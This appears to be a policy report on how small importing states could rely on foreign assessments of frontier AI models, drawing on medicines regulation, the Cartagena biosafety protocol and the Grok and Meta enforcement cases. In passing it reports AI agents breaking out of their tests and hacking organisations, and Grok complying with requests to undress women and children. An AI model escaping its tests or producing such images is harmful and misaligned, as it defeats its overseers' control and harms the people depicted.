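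The Gambia had not relied on a mistaken foreign approval. Its law required medicines to be registered before import, but the inquiry found that nobody had registered the syrups, according to Africanews' *Four Indian medicines responsible for 70 child deaths in Gambia* (2023). AFP's *The Gambia* (2023) reported that the health minister blamed the pharmacist who had authorised the import and announced the dismissal of the regulator's head. *AKI Tragedy Exposed*, an investigation by the Gambian news outlet Malagen, alleges that officials had introduced a weaker process called "listing" in place of full registration.

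India had not approved the syrups for its own patients either. Its health ministry said Maiden had no licence to distribute them in India and had made them only for export. The EastAfrican's *Grief and outrage in Gambia over cough syrup deaths* reports that the ministry also said importing countries usually test such products themselves. The Gambia, however, had let the syrups in without checking them.

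Registration might have kept Maiden out, but it could not have guaranteed safe medicine on its own, because an application describes what a company intends to make and contamination happens in particular batches. Finding it requires testing the contents of bottles, so Bittaye and colleagues call for testing of imported medicines. A regulator that relies on a foreign report should therefore use some of the time it saves to test what people buy.

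### What reliance needs

A foreign report supports a statement such as "this body found this product acceptable, for these users, on this date." A regulator in Lusaka needs to know about a product in Lusaka today. It can get from one to the other if five conditions hold:

1. The body that wrote the report is competent and independent of the company.
2. The regulator can read the full report, including the evidence.
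3. The local product is the same as the one the body assessed.
4. The risks are similar in both places, or the regulator has checked the differences.
5. Somebody tells the regulator when the product changes or the body changes its mind.

A prequalified malaria tablet comes close to meeting all five conditions. WHO is competent, and it shares its findings under a promise of confidentiality. The company declares any differences, and the regulator can check local conditions such as heat. WHO's route for medicines approved elsewhere also covers later changes, and the regulator aims to decide on these within 30 working days.

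### What there is to rely on for AI

An importing state can look for assessments of American and European frontier models in four main places, but it will not find anything like a medicine's approval in any of them.

The EU's AI Office has legal powers and a technical staff, which makes it the closest thing to a reference regulator for AI. But it doesn't approve models before release, so a model can be on sale in Europe without any approval from the office. Its list of models with systemic risk only identifies those that need extra attention. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send the office safety reports, but a Zambian ministry has no right to read them. South Africa's medicines regulator dealt with the same problem by signing cooperation agreements with the agencies it trusts, and an AI regulator could ask the EU for a similar agreement.

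California's SB 53 is more useful to outsiders because much of the information it requires is public. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on a new frontier model's risks when they release it, though they may redact trade secrets. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea behind the law, which is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. A Zambian official can read the disclosures for free, but California doesn't certify that they are accurate, and Singer and colleagues think the state still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate them.

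Independent evaluators sometimes get much more information than the public does. Anthropic gave METR internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

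Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is plausible, but the redactions leave a regulator elsewhere with METR's conclusion and little of the best evidence for it, much like a medicines reviewer who receives an approval letter without the assessment.

One compromise, modeled on WHO's secure website, would let a few named officials read the full text if they promise not to share it. A drug company gets quicker approval in return for its consent, but an AI developer can usually sell in the country anyway, so Anthropic would have less reason to agree. Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely. In this case a small regulator might not need the redacted evidence, which concerned the pace of AI research, not whether a chatbot is safe in a clinic. It would need the evidence if the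 redactions covered a test of whether the model helps with cyberattacks.

Finally, developers publish their own safety reports, which often contain more technical detail about a model than anyone else can provide. Their weakness is that the company is assessing its own work. METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration. An outsider could notice this only because Anthropic, to its credit, had given METR access. Most developers' reports probably don't get this kind of outside review.

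A regulator can still give these sources some weight. If a developer admits in its own report that a model helps novices with dangerous biology, an official can safely believe it, because the company had a strong incentive not to disclose it. Reassuring results deserve less weight unless an outside evaluator has confirmed them.

### Is it the same product?

Medicines regulators check details such as a product's ingredients, strength and manufacturing process, but even these checks can be difficult. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo cite a 2021 study that found the American and Canadian regulators did not publish the exact composition or factory addresses of generic drugs, so a foreign official couldn't confirm that a drug matched the version approved in either country.

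The name of the model is not enough to identify an AI product. Two products built on the same model can behave differently because their providers use different hidden instructions, filters or tools, such as web search. One product may also use an older version of the model.

This problem arose before the US midterm elections in November 2026, when a test commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good checked seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the public website.

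Anthropic says the two versions of Claude can differ, though the dispute doesn't settle by how much. If Anthropic is right, a good result on the public app may not apply to a clinic's assistant that uses the API, and a bad result through the API may not apply to the app. A report that doesn't record which version the testers used is of little help to a regulator that relies on it.

The South African regulator treated a familiar drug in a new dosage form or combination as a new medicine. A tutoring service built on a well-known AI model is similar. Its regulator could rely on foreign evidence about the model but would have to assess the service as a new product.

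A small regulator can partly check sameness by repeating some of the foreign test. Suppose the report states that the product refused 190 of 200 harmful requests, or 95%. If the local product is the same, its results should vary by chance with a standard deviation of:

√(200 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 3.1

A local score of 187 would therefore be unremarkable. A score of 170 would be more than six standard deviations below 190, so the product must differ in some way. The check would take a day or two and need only ordinary access.

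The check works only if the regulator has the original requests. Evaluators often keep them secret so that developers can't train a model to pass, but they could share some in confidence or run the check themselves on the Zambian product. A matching score would make a large difference in refusals unlikely, but it would not prove that the products are identical.

### Local risks and later changes

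Medicines reviewers ask whether local patients, diseases or storage conditions could change the result. For AI, whether local conditions matter depends heavily on the kind of harm. A model that can write working attack software in London can also write it in Lusaka, so a British evaluation of that ability should still apply there. But the quality of the model's medical advice in English may have little to do with the quality of its advice in Bemba.

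This division suits small regulators. A foreign report is most useful to them for dangerous capabilities, which they can't easily test themselves. They can test how a model handles local languages and uses, which the report is most likely to leave out. They can rely only partly on foreign tests of safeguards, because a model that refuses a request in English may agree to it in another language. They should repeat a sample of those tests in the languages that people in the country speak.

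Of the conditions for relying on a foreign regulator, AI is furthest from meeting the one on later changes to the product. South African reviewers complained that companies slipped in changes to a medicine that the foreign regulator had not yet approved, and that finding these changes took up some of the time saved by relying on its review. An AI developer can change its model without telling anyone, so even a quick foreign evaluation may describe a version that has already been replaced.

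The foreign body may also revise its conclusions. If a medicines agency withdraws an approval over a newly discovered side effect, every regulator that relied on it needs to know quickly. An AI evaluator may find a serious new flaw a month after publishing its report, but it has no list of the governments that used it. A published correction would reach most of them, but a subscription list would be better and would cost almost nothing.

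### A sample clause

A reliance clause in an AI law could read as follows:

1. The regulator may use an assessment by any body on its published list when it decides whether to allow, restrict or ban an AI system.
2. A provider who wants the regulator to use an assessment must supply the full report. If anything is missing, the provider must state what kind of evidence it is and who removed it.
3. The provider must name the model version, instructions, filters and tools in its product, and declare every difference from the product that the body tested.
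4. The regulator must test the product in any local language, and for any important local use, that the report does not cover.
5. The provider must report a change to the product within five working days of learning about it, and must pass on any correction or withdrawal of the assessment.
6. The regulator makes its own decision, gives its reasons and may disagree with the body.

The clause rewards providers that hand over a report with less local testing. A Zambian start-up whose American supplier refuses to hand one over commits no offence, but its product has to go through more local tests. This works only if the provider needs something from the regulator. In Vietnam, a foreign assessment could count towards the conformity assessment of a high-risk system. In a country without such a requirement, the clause could apply to products that public hospitals and schools want to buy.

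Suppose 40 products a year use the clause. Together they are built on ten underlying models, and each product changes three times a year. The volumes and times are again invented.

| Work | Cases a year | Days per case | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a foreign report on a model | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Checking that a product is the same | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Testing local languages and uses | 40 | 8 | 320 |
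| Reviewing later changes | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Total | | | 570 |

At 220 working days a year, this takes about 2.6 officials. Three officials would cost $93,000 a year, using the figure of about $31,000 each assumed for Kenya. Access to the models, at $500 per product, would bring the total to $113,000. The regulator would also have start-up costs, such as training, secure storage for confidential reports and negotiations with the bodies on its list.

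Reading foreign reports takes less than a tenth of the time, and local testing takes more than half. The estimate is quite sensitive to how often products are updated. If every product changed monthly, the total would rise to 930 days, or the work of more than four officials. The regulator could limit the increase by rerunning an automatic set of test questions after each change and looking closely only when the answers get worse.

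If developers refused to supply full reports, more local testing could make up for some of the missing evidence, but not for evidence about dangerous capabilities. For those capabilities, the regulator would have to decide how far to trust a summary with the best evidence redacted.

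## Import consent under the Cartagena biosafety protocol

A regulator that wants a foreign AI developer's test results usually has to ask for them as a favour. By contrast, the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2000, requires an exporter of a new genetically modified seed to supply information about it and wait for the importing state's answer before the first shipment. Much of the treaty's record over more than twenty years is discouraging.

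### Seeds that importers couldn't assess

Companies began selling genetically modified crops widely in the mid-1990s, mostly in North America. Modified maize is hard for an importing state to assess. People can eat the grain, but farmers can also plant it, and its pollen can then fertilise local varieties. Whether this does harm depends partly on local plants and insects, but the company that holds the test data is abroad.

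In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American food aid that contained genetically modified maize, partly because the government doubted that anyone had shown the maize to be safe for Zambians. Some of its neighbours accepted the maize on condition that it be milled first, so that nobody could plant it.

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) covers living modified organisms, which are living things with a new combination of genes created using modern biotechnology. Modified maize grain counts because it can sprout, but flour milled from it doesn't. The treaty's preamble refers to the "limited capabilities of many countries" to cope with the risks from these organisms.

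### Consent step by step

The full procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies to the first shipment of an organism that people will release into the environment, such as seed for planting. It doesn't apply to organisms in transit or to those that stay inside a laboratory. If a Brazilian company wanted to sell a new maize seed in Zambia, the steps in Articles 8 to 10 would be:

1. Brazil's government notifies Zambia's biosafety authority in writing, or makes the company do so. Brazil must also have a law requiring the company's information to be accurate.
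2. Within 90 days, Zambia acknowledges the notification. It states whether the file looks complete, and whether it will decide under its own law or under the treaty's procedure.
3. Under the treaty's procedure, Zambia also tells the company within those 90 days whether it must wait for written consent. The alternative is to let the company ship after at least 90 days if it hears nothing more.
4. If Zambia requires written consent, it has 270 days from the notification to approve the seed, ban it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions.

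The days Zambia spends waiting for answers don't count toward the deadline. If it asked a question on day 150 and the company took 100 days to reply, the deadline would move from day 270 to day 370.

If Zambia misses a deadline, the company still can't ship. Silence counts as permission only if Zambia has expressly chosen that option in step 3. This matters a great deal to a ministry with two biosafety officers, since a product can't enter just because they are behind on reviews. It is much harder on the exporter, because the treaty doesn't limit how long Zambia can extend the deadline.

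Under Article 12, Zambia can change an import decision at any time in light of new scientific information, and the exporter can ask for a review if circumstances change.

### Making the exporter pay

Someone has to assess the seed's risks. Under Article 15, the importing state can do the assessment itself, require the exporter to do it, or require the exporter to pay for it.

A company's assessment of its own seed will be very different from one it only pays for, because the company has an obvious interest in the result. If the company only pays, Zambia can choose the scientists, who then have less reason to please the company. Either way, Zambia needs at least one person who can read the report and notice what is missing.

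Companies can mark information as confidential, but under Article 21 they can't keep secret a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment or any plans for responding to an emergency.

### Grain, and a shared website

Most modified crops cross borders as grain for food, animal feed or processing. Exporters wanted a lighter procedure for this trade, and Article 11 provides one in which nobody has to notify each importing state separately. Instead, a state that approves a crop for its own market must post the decision and some basic information on a shared website, the Biosafety Clearing-House, within 15 days if it might also export the crop as grain.

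An importing state can then decide under its own law. A developing country without such a law can announce through the clearing-house that it will decide within 270 days, based on a risk assessment. If it doesn't decide, that counts as neither consent nor refusal.

This saves exporters a lot of paperwork, but an importing state has to watch the website and act, whereas for seed it can wait for a letter. States also use the clearing-house to publish their laws, import decisions and summaries of risk assessments, so an official in Lusaka can find out for free how other governments judged the same maize.

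### What happened in practice

The treaty now has 173 parties, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework*. CBD's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020) has the best figures on how well they carry out the treaty. The secretariat of the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, compiled the analysis mainly from national reports. Of the parties it compared, 51 (55%) had all the necessary laws and other measures in place, only eight percentage points more than about a decade earlier.

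| Region | Measures fully in place | Partly in place |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 100% | 0% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 81% | 19% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 63% | 38% |
| Africa | 30% | 57% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8% | 77% |

Governments reported these figures themselves, and about 70 parties hadn't filed a complete report in time, so the real figures are probably worse. The parties later noted the slow progress "with grave concern" in a decision published by the CBD.

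Few parties used the full consent procedure. In that reporting period, 19 parties received a notification about an organism for release and 15 took a decision. Seven approved an import with conditions, two approved one without conditions and two refused. Most biosafety offices never handled a file like the Brazilian company's, so their staff got no practice. IISD, a sustainability think tank, reports a separate survey in which 66 parties had never assessed the risks of a modified organism.

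The clearing-house did much better, growing from 650 decisions in January 2012 to 2,134 in January 2020. The share of decisions with a risk assessment rose from 79% to 96%. Most of the decisions probably concern food and feed, since few parties took decisions on release. Developing countries and former communist economies supplied two thirds of all national records, up from half.

CBD's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) notes that governments often disclose illegal or accidental shipments in their national reports without posting them on the clearing-house website, where a neighbouring country might see them in time to act.

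### When the project money ended

In 2001 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental projects in poorer countries, began helping governments design national biosafety frameworks. The work eventually reached more than 120 countries. A framework describes the laws, offices and procedures that a country needs, but the country still has to pass the laws and pay the staff.

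In many places neither happened. In June 2026 the Compliance Committee was still following up with seven countries, including Chad, Gabon and Paraguay, that said they had partial measures but had published either nothing or only the framework from the UNEP-GEF project. It was also monitoring 18 other countries' plans to put basic legislation in place. One of them, Burundi, was developing its law with UNEP's help.

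The committee explains that technical staff can help draft a law but can't control whether it is adopted. Kenya's AI bill has had similar trouble. The senators can reject even a very good draft paid for by a donor.

Parties to the protocol have kept staff and equipment more reliably than funding. In the 2020 analysis, 94% of parties had permanent biosafety staff, although only 47% thought they had enough. Among African parties, 79% had reliable access to a laboratory that could detect modified organisms, up 11 percentage points. But only 35% of parties worldwide had predictable funding for building capacity, and the number that had raised money beyond their normal budgets fell from 44 to 31. No party in Africa or Latin America reported that its needs had been met.

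None of this shows what would have happened without the projects. The GEF Evaluation Office rated the relevance of an add-on to the frameworks project as satisfactory, but relevance only measures whether its aim was sensible. Governments are still asking for longer-term support. At talks on the wider biodiversity convention in August 2026, Chile called for programmes instead of projects, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026).

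### A regional panel for eastern and southern Africa

Article 14 of the treaty lets states make regional arrangements, as long as these don't lower the level of protection. In 2014 ministers from COMESA, a trade bloc in eastern and southern Africa, adopted a common policy on genetically modified crops. A regional panel would assess each crop once for all members, and each government would then make its own decision. East African regulators handle medicines in much the same way.

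More than a decade later, no member seems to have approved a crop because of the panel's assessment. The plan relied on members to make the final decision, but many had no working biosafety law under which to do so. Some also didn't want the crops. Kenya, a COMESA member, had banned imports of genetically modified food two years before the plan.

States have found it easier to agree on methods. In the 2020 analysis, 58% of the parties that answered had adopted common approaches to risk assessment with other countries.

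### Kenya's ten-year ban

Kenya had a better biosafety system than most of its neighbours. Parliament passed a Biosafety Act in 2009, and a National Biosafety Authority was responsible for judging applications case by case.

In September 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini published a study in which rats that ate a type of genetically modified maize developed tumours. On 8 November, Kenya's Cabinet banned imports of all genetically modified food. The journal retracted the study a year later because the sample of rats was too small to support a conclusion, but the ban lasted almost ten years.

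The ban lasted until 3 October 2022, when the Cabinet lifted it during a severe drought. Opponents sued, arguing among other things that the government hadn't consulted the public properly. The High Court suspended the Cabinet's decision that November. The Environment and Land Court dismissed one challenge in October 2023, and the High Court dismissed others in November 2024. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal stopped imports and planting again while it considered an appeal. By then, more than twelve years had passed since the ban began, compared with the 270 days the treaty allows for a decision.

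Ministers imposed the ban, not the National Biosafety Authority, so a shortage of scientists doesn't fully explain it. The authority was legally responsible for judging each product, but it lacked the political standing to stop ministers from banning them all on the basis of one bad study.

Even so, the case shows why a weak regulator can drift towards refusing everything. An official who approves a harmful product may lose their job, but hardly anyone will blame an official for keeping out a useful one. A blanket ban also takes far less work, since a Cabinet can ban ten kinds of maize in an afternoon, while assessing them might take months. Lifting the ban is harder, because someone then has to defend the safety of every product it covered.

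An AI regulator would face the same temptation. If a news story reported that a chatbot had given a child dangerous advice, a minister could ban all foreign chatbots that evening. The regulator would need its own published test results, and preferably a legal right to be heard, to argue for a narrower measure.

### Should uncertainty be a reason to refuse?

Article 10 lets a state act to avoid possible harm without scientific certainty, but the decision must still follow a scientifically sound risk assessment, and the state must give reasons for a refusal. LegaCarta's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity*, a legal summary, makes the rule sound looser than it is by saying that states may ban imports even without scientific evidence of harm.

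The best argument for precaution is that some mistakes are permanent. If a modified plant's genes spread into wild relatives, nobody can recall them. The exporter also knows the product best and profits from the sale, so it seems fair for it to bear the cost of delay. Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, adds that scientists designed most risk assessment methods for crops on land, while companies now modify a much wider range of species. A method that works for maize may miss important risks from a modified insect.

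The main argument against letting governments refuse imports when the science is uncertain is that refusal can do harm too. In Zambia in 2002, some of the harm from the government's caution fell on hungry people. And because some uncertainty always remains, a government that wants to refuse can always find a reason. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that food from the modified crops on the market was less safe than other food. That counts heavily against Kenya's ban, but less against the treaty, because those crops had already been through safety assessments.

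Precaution is therefore easiest to justify when a mistake would be irreversible and the refusal is temporary. Releasing an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities can't be undone, but a clinic can switch off a chatbot after launching it. A law could keep refusals temporary by making each one expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it and named the evidence that would change its decision. Under such a law, Kenya's ministers would have had to defend the ban nine times.

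### A consent procedure for AI models

An AI version of the treaty might require a developer to file a notice on a register shared by all participating states before releasing a frontier model. The notice would name the model and version, summarise its safety tests and give a contact for incidents. The developer would pay for an assessment by evaluators chosen by the states. Each state would then decide how people there may use the model, and post its decision and reasons on the register. Unlike Vietnam's register of AI systems, this one would list the models themselves.

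Making the developer pay could fund the tests of dangerous capabilities that a small regulator can't afford, but the few qualified evaluators would still be busy. States would also have to share the work, because separate assessments would multiply the developer's bill. To use invented prices, if 100 states each demanded their own $500,000 assessment, the developer would owe $50 million and might withdraw from the smaller markets. One joint assessment for $3 million would be a minor expense for a frontier developer.

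The protocol's confidentiality rule, Article 21, should transfer well to AI. Under a similar rule, a company could withhold details that would help competitors or attackers, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, but it would always have to publish a summary of the risk assessment.

### Models don't stop at customs

The treaty's main sanction is that modified seed stays out until the importing state agrees. This is imperfect even for seed, since 41% of parties in the 2020 analysis had not trained any customs officers to deal with modified organisms. The sanction mostly disappears for AI, because a new model can reach users in Zambia as soon as its developer releases it, whether or not anyone in the government has opened the notice.

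A biosafety office's inaction keeps the seed in Brazil, whereas people carry on using an AI model if the AI office does nothing.

A state could restore part of the original effect by applying the rule to organisations it can reach. For example, hospitals, banks and ministries might need the regulator's written consent before using a new frontier model for important decisions. But a slow regulator would leave a hospital using an older and possibly worse model, so prohibiting new models by default is sensible only for a short list of uses.

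The treaty also relies on exporting states to ensure that their companies provide accurate information. The United States, the largest producer of modified crops, never joined. Its exporters can still comply with an importing state's laws, but the treaty places no duty on the American government. An AI treaty without the United States or China would have the same gap, and it would matter more because those two countries host most frontier developers.

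### 270 days is too long

If Anthropic had notified Zambia about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the protocol's 270 days would have ended around the new year. The company released a similar model to the public in June 2026.

A long deadline also creates a queue. The average number of open files is the rate at which new files arrive multiplied by how long each stays open. If five developers each release a model every 120 days, and each file stays open for 270 days, the number of open files is:

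5 × 270 / 120 ≈ 11

Several of those 11 files would cover models their developers had already replaced. With a 30-day deadline, only one or two files would be open at a time.

The workload is manageable. Five developers each releasing a model every 120 days would send about 15 notices a year. An official who needed five working days to read each notice and write a decision would spend 76 working days a year on them, about a third of one person's working year. A small office could therefore meet a 30-day deadline if somebody else had already done the testing, but not if it had to run its own tests of dangerous capabilities.

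The treaty partly addresses frequent releases by applying the consent procedure only to the first shipment of an organism. Later shipments don't need a new review unless the importing state asks for one. For AI, the states would have to define when an update becomes a new model. A sensible rule might require a new notice when the developer retrains the model or when its score on an agreed safety test changes by more than a set amount. Developers would argue about the amount, but that is better than letting each company decide what counts as new.

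The lighter procedure for grain is probably the better template. The state where a developer is based would post basic facts about each new frontier model within 15 days of its release, and importing states could restrict particular uses at any time afterwards. Importing states would give up the right to stop a model in advance, which most of them couldn't enforce anyway, but they would get a current list of models, with a safety summary and a contact for each.

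### Certifying countries instead of products

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different way to use trade in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards for AI regulation and certify the countries that met them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries inputs such as specialised chips.

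This would leave a small regulator with less work. Under the Cartagena model, Zambia has to consider every new product, whereas here somebody else checks whether the United States and China regulate their developers properly, and Zambia only has to read the list. Trade restrictions on goods and chips also avoid part of the border problem, because customs officers can stop physical shipments.

It is much less clear how they would recognise goods made using AI. If a factory used an uncertified country's model to design a shirt, nothing about the shirt would show it. So many companies now use AI that the rule could apply to almost everything a country exports. The penalty would then be enormous, and governments would be reluctant to impose it.

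The threat also works only if large markets join in. If the United States failed certification and Zambia cut off trade, Zambia would hurt itself far more than it hurt American developers. A small importing state with no frontier developers might also lose access to chips because it hadn't passed the required law, and the biosafety record suggests that dozens of countries would pass it late. An exemption for countries without large AI developers or data centres would solve most of this problem.

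### The UN's one-year deadline

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

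A year is very little time to make a treaty. Governments decided to negotiate the Cartagena Protocol in November 1995 and adopted it in January 2000, but it didn't take effect until September 2003, almost eight years after that decision. A political declaration could be ready much sooner, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to do anything.

Guterres also argued that countries differ in their ability to deal with AI's dangers, and that those exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Cartagena Protocol goes further by letting importing states refuse a shipment. Nothing in the reports of his speeches suggests a similar right for AI models.

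Participants at the summit proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country some basic computing power. Regulators could use the pools to test open-weight models, which would remove one cost of testing, but they would still need people to run the tests.

The most achievable part of Guterres's call may be his request for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol already requires a state to tell affected countries as soon as it learns of an accidental release likely to cause significant harm across a border. A similar rule for AI would have covered the agents that broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026, if any of the organisations they hacked were abroad.

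To receive such warnings, each government has to publish a contact point, which takes one official a few minutes. In June 2026 the Compliance Committee listed 25 parties that still hadn't published one, including Brazil and Romania.

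## Enforcement against foreign AI companies

A state can order internet providers to block a foreign chatbot. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Within about three weeks, xAI or the social network X had promised all three governments changes. Nigeria has pursued Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, for more than five years, and there is no public sign that it has collected any of its fines.

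### The Grok blocks

Grok could edit photos of real people, and users told it to undress women and children. On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Two days later Indonesia became the first country to block the chatbot, according to VnExpress' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026).

| Country | Access cut | Legal ground | Access restored |
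|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Rules on prohibited online content | Early February |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | By early February |
| Philippines | 16 January | Laws on cybercrime and child sexual abuse | 21 January |

Malaysia's regulator explained its steps in the most detail. It sent X and xAI formal notices demanding technical safeguards on 3 and 8 January, and X replied on 7 and 9 January. SoyaCincau's *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (2026) reports that the regulator found the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The regulator cited Section 233 of the 1998 Act, which covers improper use of network services, so it didn't need an AI law.

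Since 2020, an Indonesian regulation has let the communications ministry block services that carry prohibited content. Officials found that Grok had no effective safeguards against turning photos of Indonesian residents into pornography, according to Michigan Public (2026). FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* reports that the Philippine telecoms regulator ordered internet providers to block Grok. The block took effect nationwide within 24 hours, according to BitPinas' *CICC to Lift Ban on Grok AI* (2026).

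An internet provider usually blocks a service by refusing to look up its address or by dropping traffic to it. This works for Grok's own website, but Grok also runs inside X, and a provider can't see which part of X an encrypted connection is using. MLex's *Indonesia temporarily cuts access to Grok AI feature on X platform* (2026) describes Indonesia's order as cutting off the Grok feature on X. To do that, a government needs X's help or has to block X as well.

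The Philippines got the most specific promise. Its cybercrime centre said Grok's developer had made contact and stated that the platform would no longer use "any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that several agencies then carried out a technical assessment before the government lifted the block. According to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis, Malaysia accepted "additional preventive and security measures", and Indonesia accepted a written commitment from X to improve the service and prevent misuse. Indonesia warned that it could suspend Grok again.

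It isn't clear whether the harm stopped. None of the three governments seems to have published a test of Grok from before and after its block, and "additional preventive and security measures" is too vague to check. A test would have cost little. Officials could have asked Grok to undress consenting adults in 300 photos, published how often it complied, and repeated the test every month. xAI's promises also could not remove the images already in circulation.

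Besides the blocks, xAI faced pressure from other governments, which had condemned the images and in some cases opened inquiries. The best evidence that the blocks themselves mattered is that the company contacted Philippine officials within days of losing access.

### Nigeria's cases against Meta

Three Nigerian regulators have fined Meta or its local subsidiary, and a court has ruled against Meta in a separate privacy suit.

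| Case | Amount | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection commission, July 2024 | $220 million | Upheld on appeal, with no reported payment |
| Advertising regulator, October 2024 | 60 billion naira (about $37 million at the time) | Struck down by a court |
| Data protection commission, February 2025 | $32.8 million | Waived in a settlement |
| Privacy suit in Lagos, September 2026 | $100,000 | Deadline for compliance fell in November |

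The three fines add up to about $290 million. The largest followed an investigation that the consumer commission began in May 2021 into a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy. Meta offered remedies in April 2024, but the commission found them inadequate (ARTICLE 19, *Nigerian Meta decision*, 2024). The joint investigation with the data protection regulator took 38 months, according to the commission's own statement (FCCPC, 2025). A tribunal upheld the fine on 25 April 2025, added $35,000 in costs and set aside one of the commission's orders. It gave Meta 60 days to pay (Onyekachi, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*, 2025).

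Meta appealed again and wrote in its court papers that it "may be forced to effectively shut down the Facebook and Instagram services in Nigeria". The commission called this blackmail and said Meta had faced sanctions for similar breaches in Texas, India, South Korea, France and Australia without threatening to leave, according to Dawn's *Facebook could be shut in Nigeria, Meta warns* (2025).

Meta stayed in Nigeria, and it would have been odd to abandon an internet market of 154 million over a $220 million fine, about half a day of the company's 2024 revenue. The commission's orders to change how Meta handled data may have worried it more, and Press Council's *Nigeria’s users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025) also considers those orders especially significant. In September 2026, almost fifteen months after the payment deadline, Meta was negotiating an out-of-court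 settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

Nigeria's data protection commission has already settled with Meta on poor terms. In February 2025, after a 17-month investigation, it fined Meta $32.8 million and ordered it to get express consent for behavioural advertising, which uses people's activity to choose the adverts they see. Meta sued. *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), a Premium Times investigation published by allAfrica, found that the October 2025 settlement cancelled the fine and all the orders. Meta paid the commission's legal fees, admitted nothing and promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve data protection. The commission can punish future breaches but can't reopen this case.

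A spokesperson for the commission defended the deal, saying that enforcement is about correcting behaviour and "not just about paying fines". Meta also agreed to support two years of training and public awareness work (allAfrica, *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement*, 2026). But the data protection lawyer Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse told Premium Times that the law already required much of what Meta promised, and saw no strong evidence that Meta now treats Nigerians' data differently.

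In the privacy suit, a Lagos judge held that Meta's contract with its users was not a legal basis for profiling them and gave the company eight weeks to comply, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*.

The advertising regulator's fine against Facebook's Nigerian subsidiary, for allegedly showing adverts without prior approval, failed because of the regulator's own mistakes. *Court Declares ARCON's N60bn Fine Against Facebook Nigeria Illegal* (Soyele, 2026) reports that the court held the regulator could not impose fines for alleged crimes without a conviction and had denied the company a fair hearing. In an earlier suit by the same regulator, Meta had argued that it was an American company outside the court's jurisdiction, according to *ARCON Suit and FCCPC Order* (Templars, 2024). A frontier developer would probably challenge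 both the legality of a fine and the court's jurisdiction.

### Would this work for a small state?

The legal basis is the easiest part for a small state to copy. Malaysia used a 1998 law and Nigeria used general consumer and data protection laws, which many importing states also have. The advertising case shows that someone needs to read the penalties clause carefully before using it.

Staffing is a bigger problem. Two lawyers working for five years on a case like Nigeria's would cost $310,000, at the $31,000 a year each assumed for Kenya. A government can afford that, but an office of three officials would have only one person left for everything else. A block is much quicker. Malaysia imposed one eight days after its first notice.

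The size of a country's market matters most when its demand is expensive to meet. Suppose a chatbot has 40,000 paying subscribers in Zambia at $20 a month. It earns $9.6 million a year there, of which about $1.9 million is profit if the margin is a fifth. A developer that cared only about Zambian profits would leave rather than obey an order that cost more than $1.9 million a year. But switching off a photo-editing feature in one country costs very little, and the developer may already be doing it for another country. Zambia could therefore probably win cheap changes that larger states also want, but not a fine as large as Nigeria's.

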